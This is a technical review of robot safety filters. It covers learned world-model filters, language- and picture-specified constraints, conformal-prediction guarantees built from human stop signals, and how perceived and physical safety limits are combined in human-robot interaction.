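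The older value function can't be used this way because a classifier's output jumps almost directly from "safe" to "failed". V then stays high for nearly every action until the last moment, so the filter can't use it to compare the risk of two actions. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the limit on how steeply V can change is proportional to the steepness of ℓ. They therefore train ℓ to change gradually by penalising slopes between safe and failed examples that differ from a chosen value. This needs no extra labels, and in a simulation it reduced the largest jumps in ℓ by 86 per cent.

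The robot had also estimated V mostly from cautious behaviour, such as never touching the bag, so its estimates for ordinary lifting were poor. The new method takes half of the practice runs from the task controller.

The table shows the results for lifting a real bag, averaged over three starting positions with 20 trials each.

| Filter | Spilled | No spill, but bag not lifted | Lifted without spilling |
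|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Abrupt switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function with the slope penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

In every trial that would otherwise have ended in a spill, abrupt switching prevented the spill but left the robot doing nothing useful. The smoother filter turned most of these trials into successful lifts. From one starting position, however, the robot still got stuck in 60 per cent of trials with the smoother filter, which sometimes pushed the arm into situations that were new to the task controller.

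### A picture of what should not happen

These filters learn one kind of failure in advance. A person who wants to forbid something else has to label new images and train a new filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the person show the robot a picture of the unwanted outcome. For example, a robot sweeping chocolates across a table might get a photograph of them in a corner where they shouldn't go.

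The robot compares its current latent state with that of the photograph and treats its state as a failure if the two are too similar. During training, it uses random images from its recordings as constraints, so it learns to avoid whichever image it is given. The researchers set the similarity threshold from labelled pairs of images. In a simulated driving test with thresholds set for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

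A picture can be as ambiguous as a sentence. A photograph of chocolates in a corner also shows a robot arm, a brush and a certain number of chocolates, and the person could be objecting to any of these. The world model's raw latent states don't indicate which, so Agrawal and colleagues trained another network to measure similarity by the positions of the chocolates. That worked because they had already decided that position was what mattered. It would not work for someone who used the picture to object to the number of chocolates.

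In the driving simulation, the adjustable filter kept the car safe from 92.4 per cent of the starting states where safety was possible, compared with 90.8 per cent for a filter trained on one fixed constraint. Without the extra network, the adjustable filter's figure fell to 83.6 per cent. On a real arm, the researchers replayed 30 sweeps towards forbidden places. The adjustable filter did better than a set of three fixed filters, each trained for a different region. It could also protect a spot between two of those regions, which none of the fixed filters flagged as dangerous. But it works only with pictures similar to those in its training data, and the similarity network needs detailed labels.

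### One filter for many instructions

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) makes the person's instruction an input to the value function. A vision-language network from an existing robot controller combines the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction into one latent state. The same scene can then have different values depending on what the person has forbidden, and the robot doesn't have to recompute the value function when the instruction changes.

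They tested the filter on simulated arms. In two tasks, placing a block and wiping up dirt, the instruction named one or two objects to avoid. In the third, stacking blocks, the instruction named the block to pick up next. They compared the general filter with filters that were each trained for one constraint. They also trained a general filter that received the objects' exact positions and an explicit code for the constraint instead of images and words. Each figure comes from 50 scenes.

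| Task and measure | No filter | Separate filters | General filter | General filter with exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 56% | 46% | 46% |
| Placing: block in the right place | 100% | 54% | 40% | 60% |
| Wiping: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 58% | 72% | 48% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| Three blocks: picked in the right order | 0% | 74% | 80% | 82% |
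| Three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 34% | 52% | 48% |
| Four blocks: picked in the right order | 0% | 50% | 64% | 94% |
| Four blocks: stack completed | 0% | 2% | 0% | 14% |

The general filter was about as good as the separate ones, but none was reliable. In the placing task, the arm still hit a forbidden object in almost half of the scenes. Knowing the exact positions didn't help, so misidentified objects can't be the main reason for those collisions. In the wiping task, exact positions reduced collisions from 72 to 48 per cent, so errors in interpreting the images or words probably mattered more there.

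Tabbara and colleagues also checked whether the filter was responding to the words or avoiding everything. They steered the arm towards an object the instruction named and then towards one it didn't. In the placing task, the arm touched the named object 26 per cent of the time and the other one 74 per cent. With objects not in the training data, the figures were 52 and 60 per cent, so the words made little difference.

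In one stacking test, the instruction used the word "cube" when the candidate blocks were cylinders. The arm still picked the blocks in the right order in 64 per cent of scenes, compared with 72 per cent when the instruction used the right word. It apparently identified them by colour. The speaker may have wanted those blocks, or may have meant a different object, in which case the robot should have asked.

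The researchers used distances in the simulator to teach the filter what counted as a failure, because vision-language models weren't reliable enough at recognising failures. They tested 11 of these models on 500 images, half of which contained failures. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95 per cent of the safe images but only 56 per cent of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 86 per cent of the failures but misclassified 64 per cent of the safe images as failures. Several models classified almost all the images as safe.

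### When the world model is wrong

A camera may not show the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used both an ordinary camera and an infrared one succeeded in all 20 trials, while a filter that used only the ordinary camera failed 85 per cent of the time. The second filter's training labels were correct, because they came from the infrared images, but hot wax and slightly cooler wax can look the same in ordinary images.

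In their other test, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. An ordinary camera can show a spill, but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, over half of the movements that caused a spill were ones the camera-only model had given less than a 20 per cent chance of doing so. A model with a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once. A robot with only an ordinary camera could be made safer by using the extra sensors during training or by making the filter more cautious, but it then intervened more than it needed to.

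A network sometimes discards information about a danger that is visible in the camera image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball rolling through a maze with a movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, which didn't require information about the block.

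Such a filter has to be either reckless or overcautious, because when it cannot distinguish a safe push from a dangerous one, it must allow both or refuse both. The researchers adjusted three designs to let through about 2 per cent of dangerous pushes, then compared them.

| What the filter used | Pairs told apart | Collisions with the block let through | Safe pushes refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
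| The world model's latent state | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate network trained only on safety labels | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 per cent of its goals, though many runs ended in a collision. In the first row, the filter's overall error rate looks acceptable because it caught nearly all collisions with the walls, which never move. This average hides a serious weakness, since the filter couldn't detect the block.

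A world model can also make wrong predictions in conditions that differ from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data didn't include a robot entering the failure region. The model predicted that a robot entering that region would jump to a safe place. The paper's remedy is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, and to detect them by training several predictors and measuring how much their predictions differ.

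Predictors trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone to a driving simulation. The car went 1.5 times as fast there as the world model expected, which in the braking example would raise the stopping distance from 1 metre to 2.25 metres. The predictors still disagreed little in the zone, and the car hit an obstacle.

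Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. Their filter uses the recent errors to decide how far the next state might be from the prediction, and acts on the lowest value of V within that range. As the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, so the filter intervened earlier and avoided the obstacle. This method can detect that a robot's brakes are weaker than the model expects, but not a danger that the camera doesn't show, because the prediction and the image will still agree.

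### Who decided what was dangerous

Researchers chose the constraints in all of these experiments. Santos and colleagues wrote the commands themselves, Tabbara and colleagues used fixed sentence templates, and the research team labeled the images of spilled sweets. The user who supplies a picture to AnySafe is hypothetical. So none of the experiments tests what happens when a speaker is wrong about the danger. The table shows which of the other errors each one tests.

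| Experiments | Vague or wrong words | Wrong object or area | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | Yes, with eight descriptions | Yes | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Yes, but not against a speaker's own meaning | Yes | No |
| Open bag and toppling blocks | No | No | Yes, with new bags and missing data |
| Smoother barrier function | No | No | Only indirectly, through spills |
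| AnySafe | No | Yes, for positions | Only indirectly |
| Tabbara and colleagues | One test with the wrong word | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Wax, rice, maze and slippery zone | No | No | Yes |

In the systems of Santos and of Feng, a remark adds to a keep-out set that already contains walls and furniture. The designs suggest that someone who mistakenly says a patch of floor is slippery would cause an unnecessary detour, but someone who mistakenly says the robot can drive through a chair couldn't remove the chair from the set. In Santos's system, however, a spill stays in the set even after somebody has mopped it up.

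With AnySafe and the filter by Tabbara and colleagues, by contrast, the picture or instruction defines everything that the filter forbids. In the placing task, the possible obstacles were a milk box, a wine bottle and a book, and the arm was free to hit any that the instruction didn't mention. If a person tells such a robot to avoid the milk but doesn't notice the wine, the filter will let the robot knock over the bottle.

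## Statistical guarantees of agreement with a human labeller

Any warning system that learns from people will sometimes fail to warn when they would have objected. A designer can't tell in advance how often this will happen with the methods that learn from stop signals, ratings and pushes. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a known limit on its miss rate, which holds even if a person has stopped the robot only 25 times.

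The person watches the robot repeat its task, usually in simulation, and ends any run that looks unsafe. The program stores the robot's last state from each stopped run, such as its position, tilt and velocity. When the robot runs on its own, the program measures how far its current state is from the nearest stored one and raises an alert if the distance is r or less. The program misses dangers if r is too small and flags harmless states if r is too large.

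### The ranking argument

The value of r comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. Suppose 26 numbers are drawn independently from the same source and the last one is hidden. The hidden number is equally likely to have any rank among the 26, from smallest to largest, so the chance that it is no larger than the 21st smallest of the other 25 is 21/26, or about 81 per cent.

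In the warning system, the numbers are distances. The program finds the distance from each of the N stored states to its nearest neighbour among the others, sorts these distances, and uses the kth smallest as r, where

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

Here ε (epsilon) is the miss rate the designer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 25 stopped runs and an ε of 0.2, (N + 1)(1 − ε) is 20.8, so k is 21. When the robot next reaches a state where the person would stop it, the system has at least an 80 per cent chance of flagging that state.

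The program compares a new state with all 25 stored states, but it compares each stored state with only the other 24. For a strict ranking, it would have to add the new state to the pool and measure every distance again, but Feldman and colleagues prove that it can skip this. Adding a state can never increase the distance from a stored state to its nearest neighbour, so leaving the new state out makes r too large, if anything, and the system flags slightly more states than it has to. With these numbers, it flags between 80 and 88 per cent of such states on average.

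The shortcut lets the program use every stopped run both to draw the region and to set the threshold, which matters when there are so few. In one comparison, a standard classifier called a random forest performed about as well, but it needed 10 of the 25 unsafe runs for calibration alone. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* describes an earlier system that also guaranteed a miss rate of ε from about 1/ε examples, but somebody first had to define a numerical safety score for it.

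The smallest miss rate this method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). With 25 stored states, the new distance has a 1 in 26 chance of exceeding all the others, and therefore any threshold chosen from them. If the designer asks for a miss rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives a k of 26, but there are only 25 distances, so the system would have to flag everything. Guaranteeing a 1 per cent miss rate without doing so takes at least 99 stopped runs.

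### Adding the runs that nobody stopped

Suppose the cautious observer from the braking example watches the robot approach people at 2 m/s and stops it at 1.7, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.4 metres. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 metres. With an ε of 0.2, k is 4, so r is 0.4 metres and the system flags the robot between 1.3 and 2.8 metres from a person. It doesn't flag the robot at 1 metre, because every run ended before the robot got that close. The system would raise an alert as the robot drove towards somebody, but not if a person stepped out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead.

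Feldman and colleagues get better results by also using runs that nobody stopped. They take the squared distance to the nearest unsafe state and subtract the squared distance to the nearest safe one, then set the threshold with the same ranking argument. If the closest safe state in the example is at 3 metres, the new system flags everything closer than about 2.5 metres. This closes the gap near the person and removes the false alarms between 2.5 and 2.8 metres.

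### Unsafe runs without a warning

The limit on missed states also applies to whole runs. Every run that the person would stop ends in a state like the stored ones, and the system has at least a 1 − ε chance of flagging that state. An earlier alert can only help. So at most a share ε of the unsafe runs will pass without any alert. If β (beta) is the share of all runs that are unsafe, then

P(unsafe and no warning) = P(no warning, given unsafe) × P(unsafe) ≤ εβ

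In the first test, a simulated drone flew through a room with four obstacles unknown to its controller and crashed in 52 per cent of flights. A program labelled the collisions, so no human judgement was involved. With an ε of 0.2, at most 10.4 per cent of all flights (0.2 × 0.52) should crash without a warning. In 50 test flights with the warning system, none crashed, though the alert went off often.

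The limit applies to the miss rate averaged over all the batches of runs that the person might have labelled, so the miss rate from a single batch can exceed it. For the more common version of the method, which sets calibration data aside, how much the miss rate varies between batches is known exactly. With 25 calibration examples and a k of 21, about one batch in eleven would give a system that misses more than 30 per cent of unsafe runs. Feldman and colleagues simulated their own version with 30, 60 and 120 unsafe examples and found that the miss rate varied less between batches as the number of examples grew.

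A designer also needs a reliable value for β. Feldman and colleagues use the share of labelled runs that were unsafe, or a more cautious estimate from a 2024 paper by Vincent, Feldman and Schwager. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) shows that the 2024 paper's reasoning is wrong. The 2024 paper used a form of conformal prediction that returns a set of possible outcomes for the next run. This method can reach its stated confidence by returning "safe or unsafe" often enough, which is always correct but gives no information about the failure rate. Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary confidence intervals for proportions instead. If 52 of 100 runs are unsafe, such an interval is about 42 to 62 per cent, and using the higher figure would raise the bound from 0.104 to 0.124. The criticism doesn't affect the limit on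 the miss rate.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms, since a system that always sounds its alert has a miss rate of zero. The number of false alarms depends on how well the system's measure of distance separates safe states from unsafe ones. In a second test, one of the researchers watched videos of 200 simulated flights by a camera-guided drone and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss a gate. The program reduced each image to 400 numbers before comparing it with others. The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four methods of reducing the images, but the false alarms differed. Two simple statistical methods produced fewer of them than CLIP, a large network trained on other images. The maze filters that Mootz and colleagues compared differed in the same way.

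Designers can limit false alarms instead of missed failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a detector for a two-armed robot that sets its threshold using only successful runs. This is convenient when failures are rare or expensive, but it gives no guarantee about how many failures the detector will miss.

### Keeping the robot out of the flagged region

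Feldman and colleagues went further and forbade the simulated drone to enter the flagged region. They used 25 recorded crashes and an ε of 0.1, and compared this approach with three alternatives over 50 flights each.

| Controller | Flights that crashed |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Flagged region as a constraint | 32% |
| Flagged region as a milder penalty | 30% |
| Switch to the action with the lowest learned risk | 50% |
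| Original, with a backup that returns to known safe paths | 14% |

The constraint worked poorly because the recorded crashes all came from the original controller. The constrained drone curved away from the places where that controller had crashed, then hit the corners of the obstacles. If a drone obeys the constraint perfectly, all its remaining crashes happen outside the flagged region, so a warning system based on that region misses them all.

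The backup method avoids much of this problem by leaving the original controller in charge until there is an alert. Until then, the drone flies as it did in the labelled runs, so the warnings remain reliable. The program checks the controller's plan some way ahead. If any planned state is in the flagged region, the drone heads for the nearest recorded flight that stayed out of the region and follows it for a while before the original controller resumes.

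The 14 per cent is still well above εβ, which is 5.2 per cent here, because εβ bounds only crashes without a warning and the backup can also crash after a warning. In a larger comparison with 500 flights for each of ten values of ε, the crash rate was roughly εβ. Feldman and colleagues call this a heuristic guarantee because it assumes that the backup rarely fails. The backup also needs safe flights to return to. To prepare a real drone, they had to start with a controller that already avoided obstacles to some extent, because one that ignored obstacles almost always crashed and left no safe flights to follow.

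For that test, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights in a realistic 3D model of the room and stopped 52 of them because the drone passed too close over a table or tried to go under it, flew through a ladder, or came too near a gate. The team wanted a failure rate of 5 per cent, so they set ε to 0.05/0.52, or 0.096. They then flew the real drone 30 times, five times on each of six routes. It flew higher over the table than the original controller had in simulation, went around the ladder and didn't get stuck at the gate. On one route, according to Feldman and colleagues' project page, no warning went off and the original controller flew the whole way.

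These flights show that labels from a simulation can change a real drone's behaviour in the intended way, but not that the failure rate was 5 per cent. The team compared the real flights with simulated ones and didn't report how many of the 30 the labeller would have stopped. Even 30 faultless flights would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

### After the robot changes

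The same problem arises without any new constraint if the robot starts from different places or somebody rearranges the room. Feldman and colleagues describe the change by a number d, which is 0 if the new failures are distributed like the old ones and 1 if they have nothing in common. The share of unsafe states that the system flags can fall by as much as

N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²)

With 25 stopped runs and a d of 0.1, a system designed to miss 5 per cent might miss 23 per cent, which is 18 percentage points more.

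To test this, they varied how often the simulated drone started on each side of the room. When all the labelled flights had started on one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started on the other. When a quarter of the labelled flights had started on the second side, the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent regardless of how many test flights started there. The labelled runs therefore need to include every kind of failure, but the proportions matter less.

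If the old data do cover the new situations, a designer can reweight the data. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, used recordings of a real robot arm to test the error margins around a world model's predictions. They set the margins mostly on small movements and tested them mostly on large ones. Margins designed to contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time did so only 55 per cent of the time. Giving more weight to the calibration examples that resembled the new movements raised this to 91 per cent, although the 500 weighted examples then gave only about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't help the constrained drone at the corners if the original controller never crashed there, because the data would contain no such crashes to weight.

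Another approach is to limit how much the robot's policy may change. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that using a conformal guarantee to choose a policy invalidates the guarantee, because the choice depends on the data behind it. Their method starts with a policy known to be safe and uses data from it to limit how much more likely the new policy may be to take any given action. They tested this on medical question answering and molecule design, among other tasks, but not on robots. The original drone controller could not have served as the safe starting point, because it crashed in half its flights.

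Changing a robot's policy can also change how people near it behave. Pedestrians who cross calmly in front of a slow car may hesitate or run in front of a fast one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates after every change and widens the safety margin before the next one. Suppose pedestrians have stayed within 0.8 metres of their predicted paths, at the required level of confidence, and the new policy could shift them by at most another 0.3 metres. The new margin is then 1.1 metres. The 0.3 metres is hard to determine because the method assumes a known limit on how sharply people react to the car, and somebody who suddenly jumps back might exceed it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar allowance to controllers that use barrier functions.

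A robot could also keep learning during use. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* updates the robot's uncertainty using occasional feedback from an expert, so the robot can adjust when conditions or the expert's behaviour change.

### When the labeller is wrong

In the theorem, "unsafe" means that the labeller would stop the run. Twenty-five stops by the trusting observer from the braking example would meet every condition of the theorem, and the system would flag at least 80 per cent of the moments when this observer would stop the robot in future. But because this observer trusts the robot too much, the alerts could come too late for the robot to stop.

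The cautious observer's labels would produce unfounded alarm instead. Labels may also depend on how people watch. The drone's labeller watched simulated flights on a screen, and might have wanted more space when standing next to the real drone. If so, the guarantee would not hold in the real room, even if the drone flew exactly as it had in the simulation.

Labels from physics avoid the labeller's errors. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, adapted the method for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose behaviour isn't fully known. A simulated flight counted as unsafe if its sideways acceleration reached half the acceleration of gravity, and the system had to give a warning 0.25 seconds before that happened. With 50 unsafe flights as data, the system's miss rate stayed within the allowed limit. Each miss was a real breach of the acceleration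 limit, at least in the simulator. But a simple rule that compared the predicted acceleration with the known limit did at least as well as the learned region. Learning from examples is therefore most useful when nobody can write the limit down, but then it is also hard to check whether the labeller is right.

Mootz and colleagues also took their labels from simulation. A push counted as hazardous if a backup controller could not recover afterwards, which is close to the definition of actual safety. By the same ranking argument, a 2 per cent limit on misses requires at least 49 recorded hazards. If the backup works as assumed, the ball has at most a 2 per cent chance at each step of leaving the recoverable states, but that risk can add up over a long run.

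Even a valid guarantee may not apply to the part of the system that controls the robot. AnySafe uses conformal prediction to set the similarity threshold, but the filter then applies that threshold to its value function, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the errors in the value function are small.

### Labellers who disagree

If two people have labelled runs, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a flagged region from each person's stops and checking what share of the other person's stops it contains. If both shares are close to 1 − ε, the designer can pool the data. If not, the two people probably mean different things by "unsafe", and the designer should have the robot use the union of the two regions, which meets the guarantee for each person separately.

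The check needs a fair amount of data. If ε is 0.2 and the second person has stopped ten runs, the first person's region should contain about eight of those stops. Even if the two people agree completely, the region will contain six or fewer about one time in eight by chance. Feldman and colleagues did not try the check on real disagreements, since a single researcher provided the labels in each of their experiments with human feedback.

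Taking the union makes the robot more cautious with every labeller added, because it has to avoid everything that any of them objects to. False alarms can also add up. If each of five regions causes a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe runs, the union could cause one in up to half of them. Keeping each labeller's data separate also weakens each guarantee. Fifty stopped runs from one person can guarantee a miss rate as low as 2 per cent, but ten from each of five people can guarantee only 9 per cent for each person.

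A majority vote would keep the region smaller, but *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) points out that, when experts vote on the calibration labels, the guarantee applies to the outcome of the vote and not to the truth. Asking more experts often doesn't settle the disagreement. If two trusting observers outvoted one cautious one, the robot could come within half a metre of a person.

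The union does better in that case because the cautious observer's region starts much farther out, so the robot gets a warning while it can still stop. But the union doesn't protect against a mistake that all the labellers make. Two people who both think the robot can brake at 4 m/s² will pass the check for agreement, and both their regions will start too close to the person.

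## Fitting limits to particular people without giving up actual safety

If everyone who teaches a robot overestimates how well it brakes, engineers can correct the error by measuring its braking. A robot can therefore obey two limits, one learned from people and one that engineers calculate from its real dynamics.

### The stricter of two limits

The simplest way to join the limits is to allow only states that are both actually safe and judged safe. Each limit has a value function, and the robot acts on the smaller value:

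V = min(V_real, V_person)

In the braking example, the robot moves at 2 m/s and starts braking at 2 metres for the cautious observer. The trusting observer would let it continue to half a metre, but it still starts braking at 1 metre, the distance it needs to stop. The rule handles both unfounded alarm and unfounded confidence because a person's judgement can make the robot more careful than safe stopping requires, but never less. Pandey and colleagues' index has a similar floor, which no value of the personal exponent ρ can lower.

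This protection depends on the accuracy of the engineers' measurement. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 1.5 m/s², it needs 1.33 metres to stop. With the trusting observer, it would start braking at 1 metre and hit that person at 1 m/s. With the cautious observer, it would stop in time, but only because that person's limit happens to cover the engineers' mistake.

The rule slows the robot down. Suppose the robot is 3 metres away and has to stop right beside the person. Under the physical limit alone, it travels at full speed for 1 second and brakes for another. Under the cautious observer's limit, it travels at full speed for half a second and brakes gently for two. The extra half second adds up to about eight minutes over 1,000 deliveries, which many workplaces would accept. A fixed margin, such as treating obstacles as twice their size, avoids having to learn anyone's limit but slows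 the robot down around everybody.

Some limits make a task impossible rather than just slower. A person who wants 2 metres between themselves and even a stationary robot can never take anything from it. If several people are present, the robot has to respect all their limits, much as it does when labellers disagree. If two people stand 3 metres apart and each wants 2 metres, there is no acceptable place for the robot between them, although a robot parked there would hurt neither. A robot that respects everyone's limits now may be unable to keep doing so, because backing away from one person brings it too close to another.

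### When no action satisfies every limit

Maithani, Arab and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, point out that a robot in a safe state may have no action that keeps to every limit. They consider a robot arm near a worker's head and hand. Their controller treats the limit around the head as a hard constraint but lets the arm break the one around the hand at a cost. In simplified form, the arm chooses the motion that minimises

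(change to the planned motion)² + βδ²

where δ is the amount by which the motion exceeds the hand's limit, and β is a weight that the designer picks.

Suppose the task calls for 2 m/s towards the hand and the hand's limit allows 1 m/s. The best δ is then 1/(1 + β). With a β of 1 the arm moves at 1.5 m/s, and with a β of 9 it moves at 1.1 m/s. A soft limit therefore lets the arm exceed the limit even when it could have slowed to 1 m/s. Raising β shrinks the excess but never removes it.

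In 40 runs on a real arm, an operator moved their head and hand around while the arm followed set paths. The arm consistently avoided the head, but a hand that approached slowly could touch it. Maithani and colleagues consider this ideal for collaboration, though they would raise β for tasks with sharp tools. They also prove that softening the hand's limit never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. This doesn't guarantee that a solution always exists, since a head could still move towards the arm faster than the arm can retreat.

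A designer could use the same arrangement for perceived safety, replacing the head's limit with the physical limit and the hand's limit with the person's own. Between the two people 3 metres apart, the robot would then come closer than either likes, but would always leave itself room to stop.

### Letting people choose the filter's settings

People who can't state a limit can often say which of two runs they preferred. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used such comparisons to set four parameters in the barrier filter of a four-legged robot. The first, α, controls how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle, as γ does in the braking example. The second, φ, allows for errors in following commands. The other two, a and b, allow for errors in locating obstacles. Engineers can calculate values of a and b that guarantee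 safety, but the calculation assumes worst-case errors. In simulation, a robot using the calculated values stayed safe but never reached its goal.

In each round, the robot made three runs with different settings. A user compared them and also labelled each one safe or unsafe. The method assumes that every setting has a hidden utility r, and that the user prefers the first of two settings with probability

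1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/c))

where c represents the user's inconsistency. With a c of 1, a setting that is 2 points better wins 88 per cent of the time. Settings below a certain utility count as unsafe. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a smoothly varying quantity from a few measurements and keeps track of the uncertainty, extends the feedback to similar settings. The program then tries settings that could plausibly be the best. It skips any whose estimated utility, minus half a standard deviation, falls below the threshold. This makes unsafe runs rarer but doesn't rule them out.

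There were 13,310 possible settings. The user was satisfied after 40 rounds (120 runs), of which 30 were in simulation, 7 in a laboratory and 3 on grass. The robot could then walk between the obstacles, and the simulated runs had involved only minor safety violations.

However, tuning to the user's preferences gave up the guarantee. The value of b calculated to guarantee safety was 0.485, but the search only went up to 0.05, so the user could never have picked it. The final setting, preferred on grass, also allowed deeper violations than the one preferred in simulation. In theory, an error of size δ in following commands can push the barrier function below zero by up to δ²/(4φα). For a δ of 1, that limit is 0.14 with the simulation setting and 0.50 with the grass setting. Even this bound assumes that a and b are large enough.

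Preferences work well for setting a parameter like γ in the braking example, where every value is equally safe and people differ only in how early they want the robot to slow down. They are a poor way to set a margin for sensor errors, because someone who watches three good runs can't tell from them how bad a rare error could be.

### Speed limits from startled movements

Alarm can also turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. Suppose the robot in the example starts full braking at exactly 1 metre, which is enough distance to stop if the person stands still. If the robot startles them into lurching 20 centimetres forward, it hits them at about 0.9 m/s. Actual safety depends partly on how people react, so a designer can't always treat their feelings as only a matter of comfort.

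Planners can allow for this by assuming the fastest movement a person could make, but that keeps the robot far away. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) tried to make startled movements rarer instead. They had 29 people do a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. Occasionally the arm reached towards them, stopping 0 to 25 centimetres from the tablet. It approached at 0.25 m/s in one set of runs and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Two coders searched the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinks, raised eyebrows, twitches and freezing.

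This gave the researchers a share of startled reactions for each combination of speed and distance they had tried. They accepted a share of 15 per cent and drew a straight line to mark the fastest speed that should stay within it. The speeds they report fit the formula

v = 0.03 + 1.5d

with d in metres and v in m/s. Within 30 centimetres of a person, the arm moves at the lowest of three speeds: the one its task calls for, the one that injury data allow, and the one from this line. Eleven more people then tried it.

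| Distance | Speed limit | Startled, first coder | Startled, second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

Kirschner and colleagues count five of the six distances as successes, although by the first coder's figures the startle rate also exceeded 15 per cent at 5 centimetres. The speed limits for the three closest distances are extrapolations, because they are lower than any speed tested in the original experiment. At the closest distance, the arm moved at 3 centimetres per second and startled people at least a quarter of the time. Slowing it further would hardly help, so the arm would probably have to stay farther away or warn people first.

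The researchers also excluded the arm's first approach from their calculation of the limits. People didn't expect that approach at all, and they showed many more signs of startle than they did later. But the percentages probably overstate the physical danger, because a startled person may only blink, and the experiment didn't measure how often startled people moved into the arm's path.

### Operators who want help and operators who don't

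When a person is at the controls, how a robot enforces a limit affects them as much as where the limit is. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 83 people in a racing simulator. One group drove with a filter that took over completely at the last possible moment, another with a barrier-function filter, and a third with no help.

The barrier filter intervened more often than the abrupt one (30 per cent of the time against 20) but made smaller changes. Its drivers felt significantly more in control than those with the abrupt filter, and not significantly less than those with no filter. They were also more satisfied than either of the other groups, and left the track less often than unassisted drivers. The two filters didn't differ significantly in safety, so a designer can improve how a limit feels without changing the limit itself.

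Even so, some operators would rather have no help. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that blends an operator's commands to a robot arm with the arm's own suggestions. Blending can be dangerous even when both commands are safe. If the operator steers left of a post and the suggested path goes right, the average of the two may run into it. The researchers compared ignoring obstacles, penalising closeness to them, and applying a barrier constraint after the blending.

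In automatic runs, the arm spent less time touching obstacles under the constraint than under the penalty, and the contacts were shallower. The table shows averages over 40 trials.

| | No avoidance | Penalty | Barrier constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, reaching through a shelf | 44.13 | 19.30 | 16.80 |
| Collisions, moving obstacles | 13.43 | 1.55 | 2.05 |
| Jerk of the tool, moving obstacles (m/s³) | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.9 |

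The constraint is formally hard, but the program checks it only at separate moments and within a numerical tolerance, so collisions still happen. The shelf test was also deliberately difficult, with a planned path that clipped the frame.

Ten people then used the system in virtual reality to pick three cubes out of clutter, with and without the arm's suggestions. They split into two groups when ranking the six versions. One group preferred no assistance, meaning neither suggestions nor obstacle avoidance, and the other preferred suggestions combined with the barrier constraint. The researchers also combined the ratings of workload, control, assistance and safety into one score, and found no significant difference between any two versions. With so few people, the split may not appear in a larger study.

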